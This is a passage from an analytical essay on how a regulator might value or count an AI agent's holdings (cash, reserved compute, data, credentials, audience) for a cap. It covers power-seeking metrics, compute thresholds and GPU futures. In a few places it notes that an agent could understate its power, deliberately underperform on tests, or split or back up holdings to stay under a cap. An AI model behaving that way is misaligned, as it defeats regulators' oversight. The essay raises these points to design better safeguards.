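So when a formula adds up separate items, replacing exchange value with value to the holder turns an undercount into the same double count as in the with-and-without variant of the income method. Only the Shapley value gives the right total, but an appraiser must already know that total to calculate the Shapley value.

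Spare copies cause the opposite error, as they do when two owners hold identical data. If the agent backs up both the file and the key, losing any single copy leaves it no worse off, so the total is zero. An agent could stay under a cap on value to the holder by backing up everything it has.

As with the income method, the solution is to value the whole collection at once, by estimating how much worse off the agent would be without any of it. An appraiser who prefers exchange value can also value the items together, because IVSC allows a valuation to assume that complementary assets change hands together if the assumption is reasonable and stated. A buyer would pay up to $4 million for the file with its key. The example is therefore a strong argument against adding up the values of separate items, but it gives little reason to reject exchange value.

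Neither remedy helps when one agent holds the file and another holds the key. Each agent complies with its own cap, but a single message containing the key then gives the agent with the file a $4 million holding. IVSC calls the extra value of such a combination synergistic value, or "marriage value". To detect it, a regulator would have to decide which agents to value together.

### Averaging over goals

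AI safety researchers have tried to measure power without prices. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) used the attainable utility of a goal, which is the best score an agent could expect on that goal from its present position. They gave an agent a main task and a set of other goals, and penalised each action by how much it raised or lowered the attainable utility of those other goals compared with doing nothing. Such an agent would be penalised for acquiring a credential even if it never used it.

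Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, built a measure of power from the same material. Leaving out a scaling factor and the reward the agent has already received in its current state, it is:

POWER(s) = average over goals g of V*(s, g)

Here s is the agent's current state, including everything it holds, and V*(s, g) is the best score it could achieve on goal g from that state. The value of a holding is the agent's POWER with it minus its POWER without it.

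Suppose an appraiser considers three goals for the example agent and estimates its best possible score on each, from 0 to 1:

| Goal | Without the credential | With the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Win more work from the client | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Gain newsletter readers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sell forecasts | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the credential raises POWER from 0.40 to 0.67, a gain of 0.27. If the appraiser puts 80% of the weight on winning work and 10% on each of the others, the gain is 0.50. With 80% on newsletter readers instead, it is 0.08. The largest gain is about six times the smallest, although the scores are the same in all three cases. Choosing the weights gives an appraiser as much discretion as choosing the royalty rate does in the income method.

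Applying a cap also requires a dollar figure. The appraiser can ask how much extra cash would raise POWER as much as the credential does, which is the compensating sum v again. If the answer is $2 million, the credential counts as $2 million. But there may be no such sum, because no amount of money lawfully buys entry to the client's systems. The credential would then have a definite effect on POWER but no finite dollar value.

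### Why no ranking of power is complete

One response to disputes over weights is to look for a measure that works whatever the agent wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes this approach, treating a position as the set of options it gives an agent, where each option is a set of odds over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same options and some extra ones. An agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely to choose the position that gives more power.

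A stricter version requires the better position to extend the agent's options in every direction. Any agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will almost certainly prefer such a position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can extend options in this way because they help with nearly any aim, but adds that this is a considerable idealisation. Real choices usually open some options and close others, and neither version can rank choices of that kind.

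Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking can work. The proof compares how much power an agent gets from two positions, a veto and a boost, which are easy to read as holdings. Suppose four outcomes are possible. The veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others.

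| What the agent wants | Expected score with the veto | Expected score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome, with the rest equally good | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| To get one good outcome, with the rest worthless | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Each outcome has an independent random worth between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. The last row applies the POWER average to Tarsney's example and shows an exact tie. Nobody can say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about how agents get their goals, so a ranking that puts either position first will be wrong for some population of agents.

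This result counts against every cap stated as a single number. Valuing holdings in money ranks all collections of them from smallest to largest, and Tarsney's proof implies that no such ranking can match power in every case. This applies to exchange value as well as to POWER, but people can use exchange value without claiming that it measures power.

Tarsney finds the theory more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that power makes almost any goal easier to reach. The theory may predict little in a world of many competing parties. An agent with a $5 million cap is in that situation, which is where a regulator most needs help comparing modest holdings.

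### Counting reachable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power as the effective number of goals that someone can reach:

W = log₂ (sum over goals of Vᶻ)

The measure, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of V^z over all goals, where V is the probability of reaching a goal if one tries and z is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliability. Each extra bit means twice as many reachable goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. With z = 2, someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 0 bits, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

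The measure requires only a list of goals a person might have, not knowledge of their actual goals. The appraiser still has some discretion over what to list. Heitzig and Potham avoid treating every final state of the world as a separate goal, partly because the result would then depend on how finely the appraiser describes the world. Splitting each outcome into two that the person can reach just as reliably would raise the measure by one bit without changing anything the person can do.

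Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for humans, not for AI agents. They want an AI system to increase people's power and share it fairly, and their formula accounts for people's limited knowledge and the likely behavior of others. A regulator could apply it to an agent, but applying it to the people around the agent may better serve the purpose of a cap. As Tarsney points out, one party's power need not reduce another's. In a group so deferential that any member's choice of pizza topping prevails, everyone has absolute power over the pizza. Similarly, an agent's backup of its own notes might be worth a great deal to the agent and take nothing from anyone else, but a measure of value to the holder would still count it in full.

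### What an appraiser would have to know

All the alternatives to exchange value require more information than a price does.

| Measure | The agent's goals | The environment | Its other holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange value | Not needed | What buyers would pay | Needed only for items that sell as a set |
| Deprival value | Needed for value in use | Replacement and sale prices, and an income forecast | Needed |
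| Attainable utility and POWER | A list of possible goals, with weights for POWER | What each action would lead to | Needed, as part of the current state |
| Tarsney's rankings | Not needed, but many pairs stay unranked | The odds of each outcome under every strategy | Needed |
| Heitzig and Potham's bits | A list of possible goals | What each action would lead to, and how other people behave | Needed |

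Modelling the environment is the hardest part. Researchers can calculate attainable utility in small simulated worlds, where they know every state and every move. Nobody has a model that complete for an agent that trades, writes to 400,000 readers and logs into a client's servers. A regulator with one could look for dangerous plans directly and would need a cap much less.

Without a market price, an appraiser would probably ask the agent or its developer what the holding makes possible, or test the agent with and without it. The agent could understate its power when asked or deliberately do badly in the test, and either would lower its measured total.

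### What exchange value has in its favour

The people who know most about an agent's power have the least reason to report it accurately. When there are real buyers, an assessor can use exchange value, like comparable sales, without relying on those people, because a buyer's offer does not depend on the agent's aims.

Exchange value also stays the same when the agent changes. Suppose an operator upgrades the example agent's model, which raises the dataset's value to the agent from $3 million to $6 million. Under a cap on value to the holder, the agent now exceeds its $5 million limit without having acquired anything. A regulator might want that result, since the agent can do more. But the operator could hardly predict it before the upgrade, and two operators with identical holdings would face different limits because of a difference that neither could measure well.

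The US Supreme Court weighed the same trade-off in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), a dispute over a laundry that the army had taken over during the war. It accepted that a property's value to its owner can differ widely from its value to others. In the same judgment, which a National Academies Press volume quotes, the court refused to measure compensation by what the taker gains, since that may be "wholly unrelated" to what the owner loses. But its usual standard was the value that can pass from one owner to another, because that doesn't depend on one person's needs and attitudes. An owner with an unusual attachment to a property is therefore not compensated for that part of the loss. If a cap leaves out the same kind of value, the agent keeps power that hasn't been counted.

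How much this matters depends on the gap between the floor and the ceiling. If the example agent can transfer its compute contract, a buyer who needed every hour would pay up to about $3.5 million, which is also the most that losing the contract could cost the agent, so exchange value is a good enough measure. If the contract forbids resale, the floor drops to zero but the ceiling stays the same, and a cautious regulator can count the compute at $3.5 million without asking what the agent plans to do with it. If the agent can rebuild the dataset, the ceiling for it is the cost of rebuilding plus the profit lost while waiting, which came to $1.78 million in the earlier example.

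The newsletter's value has a lower bound, since somebody would buy the subscriber list, but no reliable upper bound, because no one can buy the readers' trust. The credential's value has neither, so any dollar figure for it would depend on a guess about the agent's goals.

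## Limiting quantities and permissions instead of value

A regulator who can't price the example agent's administrator credential can still decide whether the agent may have one. Other unpriced holdings allow the same approach. A rule can set a maximum number of GPU-hours, name the datasets an agent may keep, list the systems it may enter and limit its audience. Each holding j then has a limit in its own unit:

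qⱼ ≤ Lⱼ

As before, q is the quantity held, and L is the most the agent may hold. A limit of zero is a ban. The rule contains no prices, so nobody has to estimate any.

### The case for counting

The example agent has reserved 1,752,000 GPU-hours. That number is in the contract, and the cloud provider's bills will show how many hours the agent used. Valuing those hours requires estimating future rental prices or what the agent could earn with them.

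Large AI developers already keep counts of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, which the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor.

A limit on quantities can also stop a breach before it happens. A compute provider can refuse to supply another hour, and a login system can block an agent that isn't on its list. Under a cap on value, an agent can exceed the limit without doing anything if the market price of something it already holds rises.

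The best argument for limiting permissions is that a money cap allows trades that a regulator doesn't want at any price. An agent can keep a credential for a client's servers if it gives up enough cash to stay under the cap, but having less cash doesn't make it any less able to shut those servers down.

### Counts in law and in contracts

Several AI laws already use physical quantities. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI. California's law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. A developer that crosses this threshold must meet duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, but it may train as large a model as it likes.

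A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Independent evaluators would verify monthly reports, and a state office would review the cap every quarter. The cap would not limit the absolute amount, because a developer that doubles its total computing power could also double the amount it devotes to these systems. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, and developers would have a stake in that decision.

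The closest existing model for individual agents is the contract that Ye and Tan propose, which sets separate budgets for tokens, calls and dollars. Each contract also lists the agent's permitted skills, so an agent assigned to analyse data can't use a payment service even if it has technical access to one. The operator can cancel the contract at any time, and an agent that delegates work can't hand out more than its own budget.

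The contract measures how close an agent is to its limits without using prices:

utilisation = the largest of (amount used ÷ budget), over all resources and time

An agent that has used 60% of its tokens, 90% of its calls and 20% of its money is counted as 90% through its budget, the highest of the three figures. Software outside the model has to enforce these budgets, because models often exceed a tight budget that appears only in their instructions, according to earlier research cited by Ye and Tan. The budgets cover what an agent uses up, so only the list of skills limits what it continues to hold.

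*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes ceilings on agency, a property of the agent itself. The paper divides agency into how rigid an agent's preferences are, how far it works without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal. Researchers would train simple classifiers to measure all three from the model's internal activity. Nobody has yet shown that this works across different agents. Even if it does, an agent that scores low on all three could still control a large amount of wealth.

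### When the same quantity does more

A fixed quantity of compute becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the effect by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then related capability to training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about six.

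The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Across the three, plausible values range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a fixed limit on operations loosens quickly. If each of the example agent's 200 GPUs does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the whole reservation comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. In about two years, the same number of operations could train a model that takes 10²⁶ today.

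*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would cancel out that tenfold cut in about fifteen months.

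A lower threshold also covers more firms. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objects that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵, would eventually cover much smaller startups.

Any single threshold can miss an efficient developer with a dangerous model and catch an inefficient one with a harmless model.

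Algorithmic progress may be slower for small users of compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little at small scales and much more at large ones. A low compute limit might therefore loosen more slowly than a high one. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

Limiting compute may also slow software progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if AI multiplied research labour by ten with no extra compute, progress would speed up about 3.5 times. This supports limiting the compute of whole laboratories, but it gives little support for capping one agent's compute, because the agent can use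 algorithms that others have developed.

None of this is a good reason to prefer a money cap, which loosens faster because hardware also improves. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a well-known 2012 image classifier took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. Over the same period, hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient. A limit in operations would therefore have loosened 44-fold, and a limit in dollars by up to 484-fold, since the two gains multiply.

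A regulator could tighten the limit every year, but it is unclear by how much. Over two years, the range from Ho and colleagues allows for anything from no change to a 2,500-fold cut. Setting a limit meant to last several years therefore requires a forecast, even though counting a quantity on a given day does not.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that controls on dangerous AI weaken as capabilities get cheaper to reproduce, even if policy stays the same. He recommends using the time these controls provide to protect the other inputs that turn a capability into harm, which may stay scarce for longer. For an agent, access to a client's servers could be one of those inputs, in which case a limit on permissions would stay effective for longer than a limit on GPU-hours.

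### What a count leaves out

Counts leave less discretion than valuations, but still leave some. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger model's output, and a count of the final training run will omit the compute that produced that output.

Limiting one input can also push developers towards another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the second stage. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss alone could therefore encourage more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.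 Developers could also change the measured loss by choosing different training and evaluation methods, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes.

Separate limits also bring back the problem of agents converting one resource into another. An agent that has used all its GPU-hours can pay another company's model to do the work without adding to its own count. A ban on payments would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from buying anything else.

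Other holdings have no good unit of measurement. A rule can name a dataset, but the agent could train a model on it, delete the original and keep most of what was useful. Counting credentials works even less well, because one administrator account can often create others. A list of permissions therefore has to state what each one allows the agent to do.

Influence is the hardest to count. Suppose 5% of the example newsletter's 400,000 subscribers read each issue, while 60% of a rival's 50,000 subscribers do. The smaller newsletter then has more readers, 30,000 to the larger one's 20,000. Counting readers instead of subscribers would account for this, but not for some readers having more power than others, as ten of them might be government ministers. A limit on audience size is still useful against mass persuasion, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of influence.

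### A money cap with a second list

A hybrid rule would use each kind of limit where it works best. Holdings with a usable price would fall under a money cap, and the regulator would count or ban the rest:

sum of pᵢqᵢ over priced holdings ≤ C, and qⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for each unpriced holding

The money cap still blocks swaps of cash for compute, while the second list covers holdings that the formula would otherwise value at zero.

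Here is one way to apply the hybrid to the example agent, using the highest earlier figure for the compute:

| Holding | Treatment | Amount under the money cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Priced | $1.0 million |
| Reserved compute | Priced | $3.5 million |
| Proprietary data | This dataset only, with no transfers to other agents | None |
| Insider access | Banned, unless the client grants a narrow permission that expires | None |
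| Social influence | At most 400,000 subscribers | None |

The priced holdings total $4.5 million, so the agent is $0.5 million under its cap. If the regulator moved the dataset to the priced list, even the lowest of the three licence prices, $1.0 million, would put the agent $0.5 million over. The operator therefore has a strong reason to argue that nobody can value the dataset, though it no longer has a reason to argue for a low valuation.

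The regulator therefore needs a rule for deciding which holdings go on which list. It could price only holdings whose value rests mainly on observable market evidence, roughly Levels 1 and 2 of the accounting hierarchy. That would be easier than judging each holding afresh, but an operator could still influence the result by choosing a compute contract that forbids resale. The rule would also need a transition period, because if a busy market in similar datasets appeared, the agent's dataset would move to the priced list and could put the agent over its cap overnight.

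The rule would also need a default for anything on neither list. Banning unlisted holdings is safer, but a purchasing agent might then break the rule by learning a supplier's prices, which its job requires. Exempting small or routine holdings would avoid this problem but would let an agent accumulate many of them.

### The work an agent can no longer do

Separate limits on each resource can forbid harmless combinations. Suppose an agent may hold up to one million GPU-hours and one dataset. An agent that holds the 1.2 million GPU-hours it needs and no data breaks the rule, even if its holdings are worth less than those of an agent at both limits. A cap on total monetary value would let each agent choose the mix that suits its work.

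Bans prevent more useful work. Without the credential, the example agent can't repair the client's servers, and without patient records, a medical research agent can't search them for side effects. The regulator can't quantify these losses without doing the valuation it was trying to avoid. But its task is easier than an appraiser's, because it only has to judge whether the benefit of access outweighs the risk.

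Narrower permissions can preserve much of that benefit. The client could give the agent access to one server for one afternoon, with no power to create accounts, and withdraw the access when the repair is finished. This works well for tasks the client can define in advance, but less well when the agent has to find the fault first, because nobody yet knows which servers it will need to enter.

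## Whether compute markets reveal a price for reserved capacity

A regulator has less need to count GPU-hours if a market prices them reliably. Reserved compute is the most likely of the four holdings to gain an observable price, because many companies rent out the same chips and several exchanges want to list contracts on the rental price. That makes it the most favourable test of the comparables method. If trading can't reveal what a year of reserved GPUs is worth, it is very unlikely to reveal the value of a private dataset.

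### Why one GPU-hour has many prices

An agent can hold a claim on computing capacity in several forms, and the evidence of price differs between them.

| Form | What the holder has | Evidence of price |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Use of a chip now, by the hour, if one is free | Posted hourly rates |
| Spot rental | Use of spare chips, which the provider can take back at short notice | Posted rates that change often |
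| Reservation | A right to a set number of chips over a future period | Private contracts |
| Take-or-pay contract | The same right, with a duty to pay for hours the holder doesn't use | Private contracts |
| Owned chips | Every hour until the chips fail or become obsolete, less electricity and upkeep | Sale prices of chips |
| Cloud credits | Prepaid spending with one provider | Face value, at that provider's own rates |
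| Internal allocation | A share of a company's own machines, which the company can reassign | Usually none |

Prices also differ within each form. In August 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, wrote in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* that prices vary "dramatically" across providers, regions and contract structures. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, a publisher of GPU rental prices, said in a CME Group announcement (2026) that two companies buying exactly the same capacity "could pay wildly different prices". Silicon Data sells a benchmark meant to solve this problem, so Li has a reason to stress it, but the CFTC has no such commercial interest and takes a similar view.

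The total value of the world's computing capacity is very uncertain. The CFTC quotes an estimate from Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (July 2026) that the machines installed by the end of 2025 supply between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of computing a year. An appraiser should be able to value a single contract more precisely, because the contract names the chip and the number of hours. Still, such a wide range would be odd if GPU-hours had a well-established going rate.

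### Futures on GPU rent

A futures contract fixes a price today for something in a later month. CME Group, which runs some of the largest derivatives exchanges, planned with Silicon Data to launch two such contracts on 5 October 2026, one for Nvidia's H100 chip and one for the newer B200. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running nonstop for an average month. The exchange would list contracts for 36 consecutive months.

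These contracts settle in cash, and nobody delivers computing time. If a buyer agrees on $4.00 an hour for next June and the contract settles at $4.50, the buyer receives 730 hours × $0.50, or $365, which helps cover the higher rent it pays elsewhere.

Such contracts could help an appraiser even if no agent bought them. The example agent's 1,752,000 GPU-hours equal 2,400 contracts, 200 for each month of the year. If futures on its type of chip traded actively, the appraiser could look up a price for every month of the reservation.

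The launch of CME's compute futures was delayed. *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval by early October. The CFTC had extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and its own consultation, according to *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (EconoTimes, 2026). *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

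The consultation could not authorise anything. It proposes no new rules (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*), and it drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). On 18 November, nine days after the extended review period for CME's contracts ended, exchanges including Nodal and Architect were seeking approval for compute futures (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). Approval lets a contract trade, but an appraiser also needs enough people to trade it, for later contract months as well as the next one.

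The exchanges also disagree about what they are pricing. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes large exchanges partnering with competing benchmark providers. CME's contracts each follow one model of chip. Its rival ICE plans to use an index that adjusts computing capacity for energy use, while Architect plans contracts covering chips from several makers, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. *Injective launches ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Injective's index tracks the rental costs of five Nvidia GPUs. The CFTC adds another candidate, the price of having a model process a given amount of text.

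Appraisers of data also struggle to choose a unit of comparison. If the energy-adjusted index rose while the H100 index fell, an operator near its cap could credibly argue for using the H100 index, so the cap's rules would have to name the index in advance.

### Who supplies the prices

A rental index is a set of comparable sales that someone else has collected and adjusted. According to 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, Silicon Data gathers prices from cloud companies of various sizes, data centres that house other firms' machines, and private rentals, and turns them into a standard hourly price for each chip. It also publishes price curves that run up to 36 months ahead. Until futures trade actively, an appraiser using these curves should ask how many actual deals support the prices for the later months.

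The indexes behind CME's contracts measure on-demand rates, according to Markets Media's *CME, Silicon Data Offer First Compute Futures* (2026), so they are good evidence of what it costs to rent a chip today but weaker evidence of the price of reserved capacity.

Some inputs to compute indexes are asking prices. The CFTC notes that certain published series, which it does not name, rely wholly or partly on rates that compute providers post themselves. The other inputs to these series come from trading venues that a few participants run or dominate. The agency asks what would stop a compute provider from moving an index by changing its posted rate, steering capacity towards or away from a venue, or refusing to trade while the index provider takes its measurements.

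A cap would give some providers another reason to try this. Suppose the example agent's operator also rents out GPUs and cuts its posted rate, lowering the index from $4 to $3. The agent's reservation lets it buy at $2, so the saving falls from $3.5 million to about $1.75 million. Cutting the rate is expensive if customers can rent plenty of chips at the new price, but costs the operator very little if it has almost none left to rent.

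Silicon Data's backers have an interest too. According to *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler 2026), they include the trading firm DRW, whose head, Don Wilson, argues that compute derivatives would reduce the cost of capital. A firm that traded the futures would gain or lose money depending on where the index settled. A regulator who used the index for a cap would therefore want to know who can change its method, though the backers' interest is not evidence that the prices are wrong.

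### The regulator's doubts

The CFTC presents most of its concerns as preliminary. As it understands the market, buyers and sellers set prices mainly in two-party deals, which account for most of the economic value but whose terms are seldom disclosed. Dominant firms may be able to manipulate prices or give favoured customers better ones. Compute may also lack the interchangeable units, standard terms and trading volume that commodities underlying futures usually have.

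US rules allow an exchange to list only contracts that traders can't readily manipulate. Under the official guidance, the settlement price of a cash-settled contract should be reliable, public and timely, and should come from a market with sufficient trading. The CFTC therefore asks whether a contract should be allowed to settle to a price based on data that the agency may not be able to "observe, verify, or surveil".

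A regulator of AI agents would face the same question with little margin for error. The example agent has $1 million in cash and a $5 million cap. If its only other asset were the reservation, it would comply as long as the reservation was worth no more than $4 million. The reservation stays within that limit only while open rental costs less than about $4.28 an hour. An index that was 7% too low could hide a breach.

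Supporters of the futures can answer that trading would improve the evidence, because people who think an index price is wrong could profit by betting against it. The CFTC agrees that futures can combine the scattered views of many participants. New markets also often start with poor data. According to EconoTimes, the Hyperliquid Policy Center, which supports the contracts, points to electricity, natural gas and Brent oil as models for benchmark design. Electricity is the most encouraging of these because it has working futures markets even though buyers can't store large quantities for later.

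This answer is persuasive for a standard hour on a popular chip, but less so for the private deals, because a trader who has never seen the terms of those deals can't correct an index that omits the deals.

### From an hourly rate to a year's reservation

Even a perfect index of on-demand prices would not give the value of the example reservation, mainly because a one-year reservation should be compared with another one-year reservation. A provider may charge less per hour to a customer who commits for a year, since the provider then has fewer idle chips. Suppose a new reservation on the same terms would cost $3 an hour while on-demand rental costs $4. Nobody would pay the agent more than $1 an hour to take over its $2 contract, so the contract would sell for at most $1.75 million. The $3.5 million saving is based on the on-demand price, when it should be based on the price of a new reservation,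 which is in contracts that outsiders can't read.

Today's price also reveals little about next year's. With gold, traders keep the two in line. If gold for delivery in a year cost much more than gold today, a trader could buy some now, store it and deliver it later at a profit, so

futures price ≤ today's price + interest + storage costs

This limit doesn't apply to computing time because an unused hour is lost, as 杨 points out. A shortage next June could double the rent without letting anyone profit from today's idle chips, and a large new supply of chips could halve it.

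Futures prices for each month would deal with much of this problem. Suppose the price for the first month of the reservation is $4.00 and each later month is ten cents cheaper, ending at $2.90. The average is $3.45, and the saving over the agent's $2 price is:

1,752,000 × ($3.45 − $2.00) = $2.54 million

That is almost $1 million less than an appraiser would get by applying today's $4 to the whole year, even before discounting.

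A reservation's value also depends on whether the holder must pay for unused hours. The example agent pays only for the hours it uses, so if rents fall to $1 it can leave the reservation idle and rent elsewhere. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would owe $3.5 million for hours worth half that. Suppose the rent for the whole year is equally likely to be $7 or $1, which still averages $4. Under take-or-pay, the agent would gain $5 an hour at the high rent and lose $1 at the low one, so the contract is worth an average of $2 an hour, or $3.5 million. Under its own contract, the agent would gain $5 or nothing, an average of $2.50 an hour, or $4.4 million. An index shows no difference between the two contracts because both cover the same hours on the same chips.

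Location and networking also affect the value of reserved capacity, but the adjustments for them have no published price. Chips in one region may be useless to a client whose data can't leave another. Two hundred GPUs in one building with fast connections can train a large model together, while 200 scattered ones at the same hourly rate would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other.

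A resale ban reduces the contract's sale price to zero, but the agent may still be able to earn money by using its hours to run models for paying customers. Unless the contract forbids that too, an appraiser shouldn't accept a valuation of zero.

These adjustments change the reservation's value by a larger percentage than the hourly price, because that value is the difference between the market price and the contract price. Suppose an agent pays $2 an hour under its contract. If the true market price is $5 instead of $4, the price is 25% higher, but the agent's saving rises by 50%, from $2 an hour to $3. The gap between these percentages is smaller when the contract price is lower.

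The index still leaves much less to dispute than there is with a dataset, which has no public rate. An appraiser who starts from a public rate of $4 has to justify every departure from it.

### Three figures for the example reservation

If open rental stays at $4 all year and new reservations get no discount, an appraiser can still arrive at three different figures for the agent's contract, depending on which definition of value the appraiser uses.

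| What is valued | Calculation | Value | Total with the agent's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract at its own price | 1,752,000 × ($2 − $2) | $0 | $1.0 million |
| The saving against open rental | 1,752,000 × ($4 − $2) | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |
| The gross capacity | 1,752,000 × $4 | $7.0 million | $8.0 million |

Zero would be a reasonable estimate of the contract's exchange value if the agreed price of $2 an hour were also the market price. The argument for zero is that the agent has paid nothing yet and will pay for each hour it uses, so the contract adds nothing until then. But this method ignores the value of a discount. If a friendly provider offered the same hours at one cent each, the agent would get computing time worth $7 million for $17,520, and the contract would still be valued at zero.

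Gross capacity has the opposite fault, because it counts some money twice. Suppose the agent had $3.5 million in cash, just enough to pay for every hour. Its cash and gross capacity would total $10.5 million. If it then prepaid the contract, it would have no cash and hours worth $7.0 million, so its total would fall by $3.5 million even though it had only paid a bill early. Counting the saving instead of gross capacity gives $7.0 million both before and after the payment.

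The saving is therefore the right figure for a value-denominated cap that treats one dollar's worth of any holding like another.

A cap meant to limit power needs to count more than the saving, because the saving depends on how good a bargain the agent struck. If the agent had agreed to pay the full $4 an hour, the saving would be zero, but the agent could still run the same programs on the same 200 GPUs for as long as it could pay. Even a reservation of 20,000 GPUs at the market rate, covering about $700 million of computing time, would add nothing to the agent's counted total.

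When chips are plentiful, a reservation at the market rate gives an agent almost no extra power, because any agent with money can rent chips at that rate. In a shortage, the reservation gives the agent computing time that its rivals can't get, and it keeps them from using those chips even if the agent leaves them idle. Providers would presumably demand a deposit before setting aside 20,000 GPUs for an agent with $1 million, but the deposit might be a small part of the total price.

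The example agent could afford all the capacity it has reserved, even though its cash pays for only 500,000 hours, less than a third of the total. It pays as it goes, so it can use the first hours to earn the money for later ones. If each hour brings in more than $2, its cash balance doesn't limit how many of the reserved hours it can buy.

The best arrangement counts the $3.5 million saving toward the money cap and limits GPU-hours separately, so that a large reservation at the market rate still counts against a limit. If the rules allow only one figure, a cap on power should use the $7.0 million. That figure overstates the agent's wealth, but it doesn't shrink when the agent negotiates a worse price, and an error in the rental rate changes it only proportionally. Counting its cash, the agent would then be $3.0 million over its cap and could keep only 114 of its 200 GPUs.

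## Whether access to insiders and systems can be priced

Reserved compute has a published rental rate that an appraiser can adjust, but insider access does not. Researchers have still put numbers on some forms of access. These numbers measure three things: what someone paid for the access, what the holder gained from it, and what other people lost because of it. Competition among many buyers usually raises a price towards what the thing is worth to them, but few people can bid for access, so its price may be a tiny fraction of the gain or the loss.

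The value of access also depends on whether it is to a person or a system. An official who takes a call can still refuse a request, whereas an administrator's password lets its holder act without asking anyone.

### What a senator's former aide can charge

Many congressional aides later become lobbyists, and their clients pay partly for access to the politicians the aides used to work for. The value of that access is hard to separate from the value of skill, since a former aide who knows how bills become law might earn just as much without any friends in Congress.

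*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of lobbyists' connections from that of their expertise by looking at what happened when senators left office. A senator's departure ends the connection but leaves the lobbyist's expertise unchanged. Lobbyists who had worked for a departing senator lost 24% of their revenue. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. Its suddenness is hard to explain by weaker aides having worked for weaker politicians and faded along with them, though that might have explained a gradual decline.

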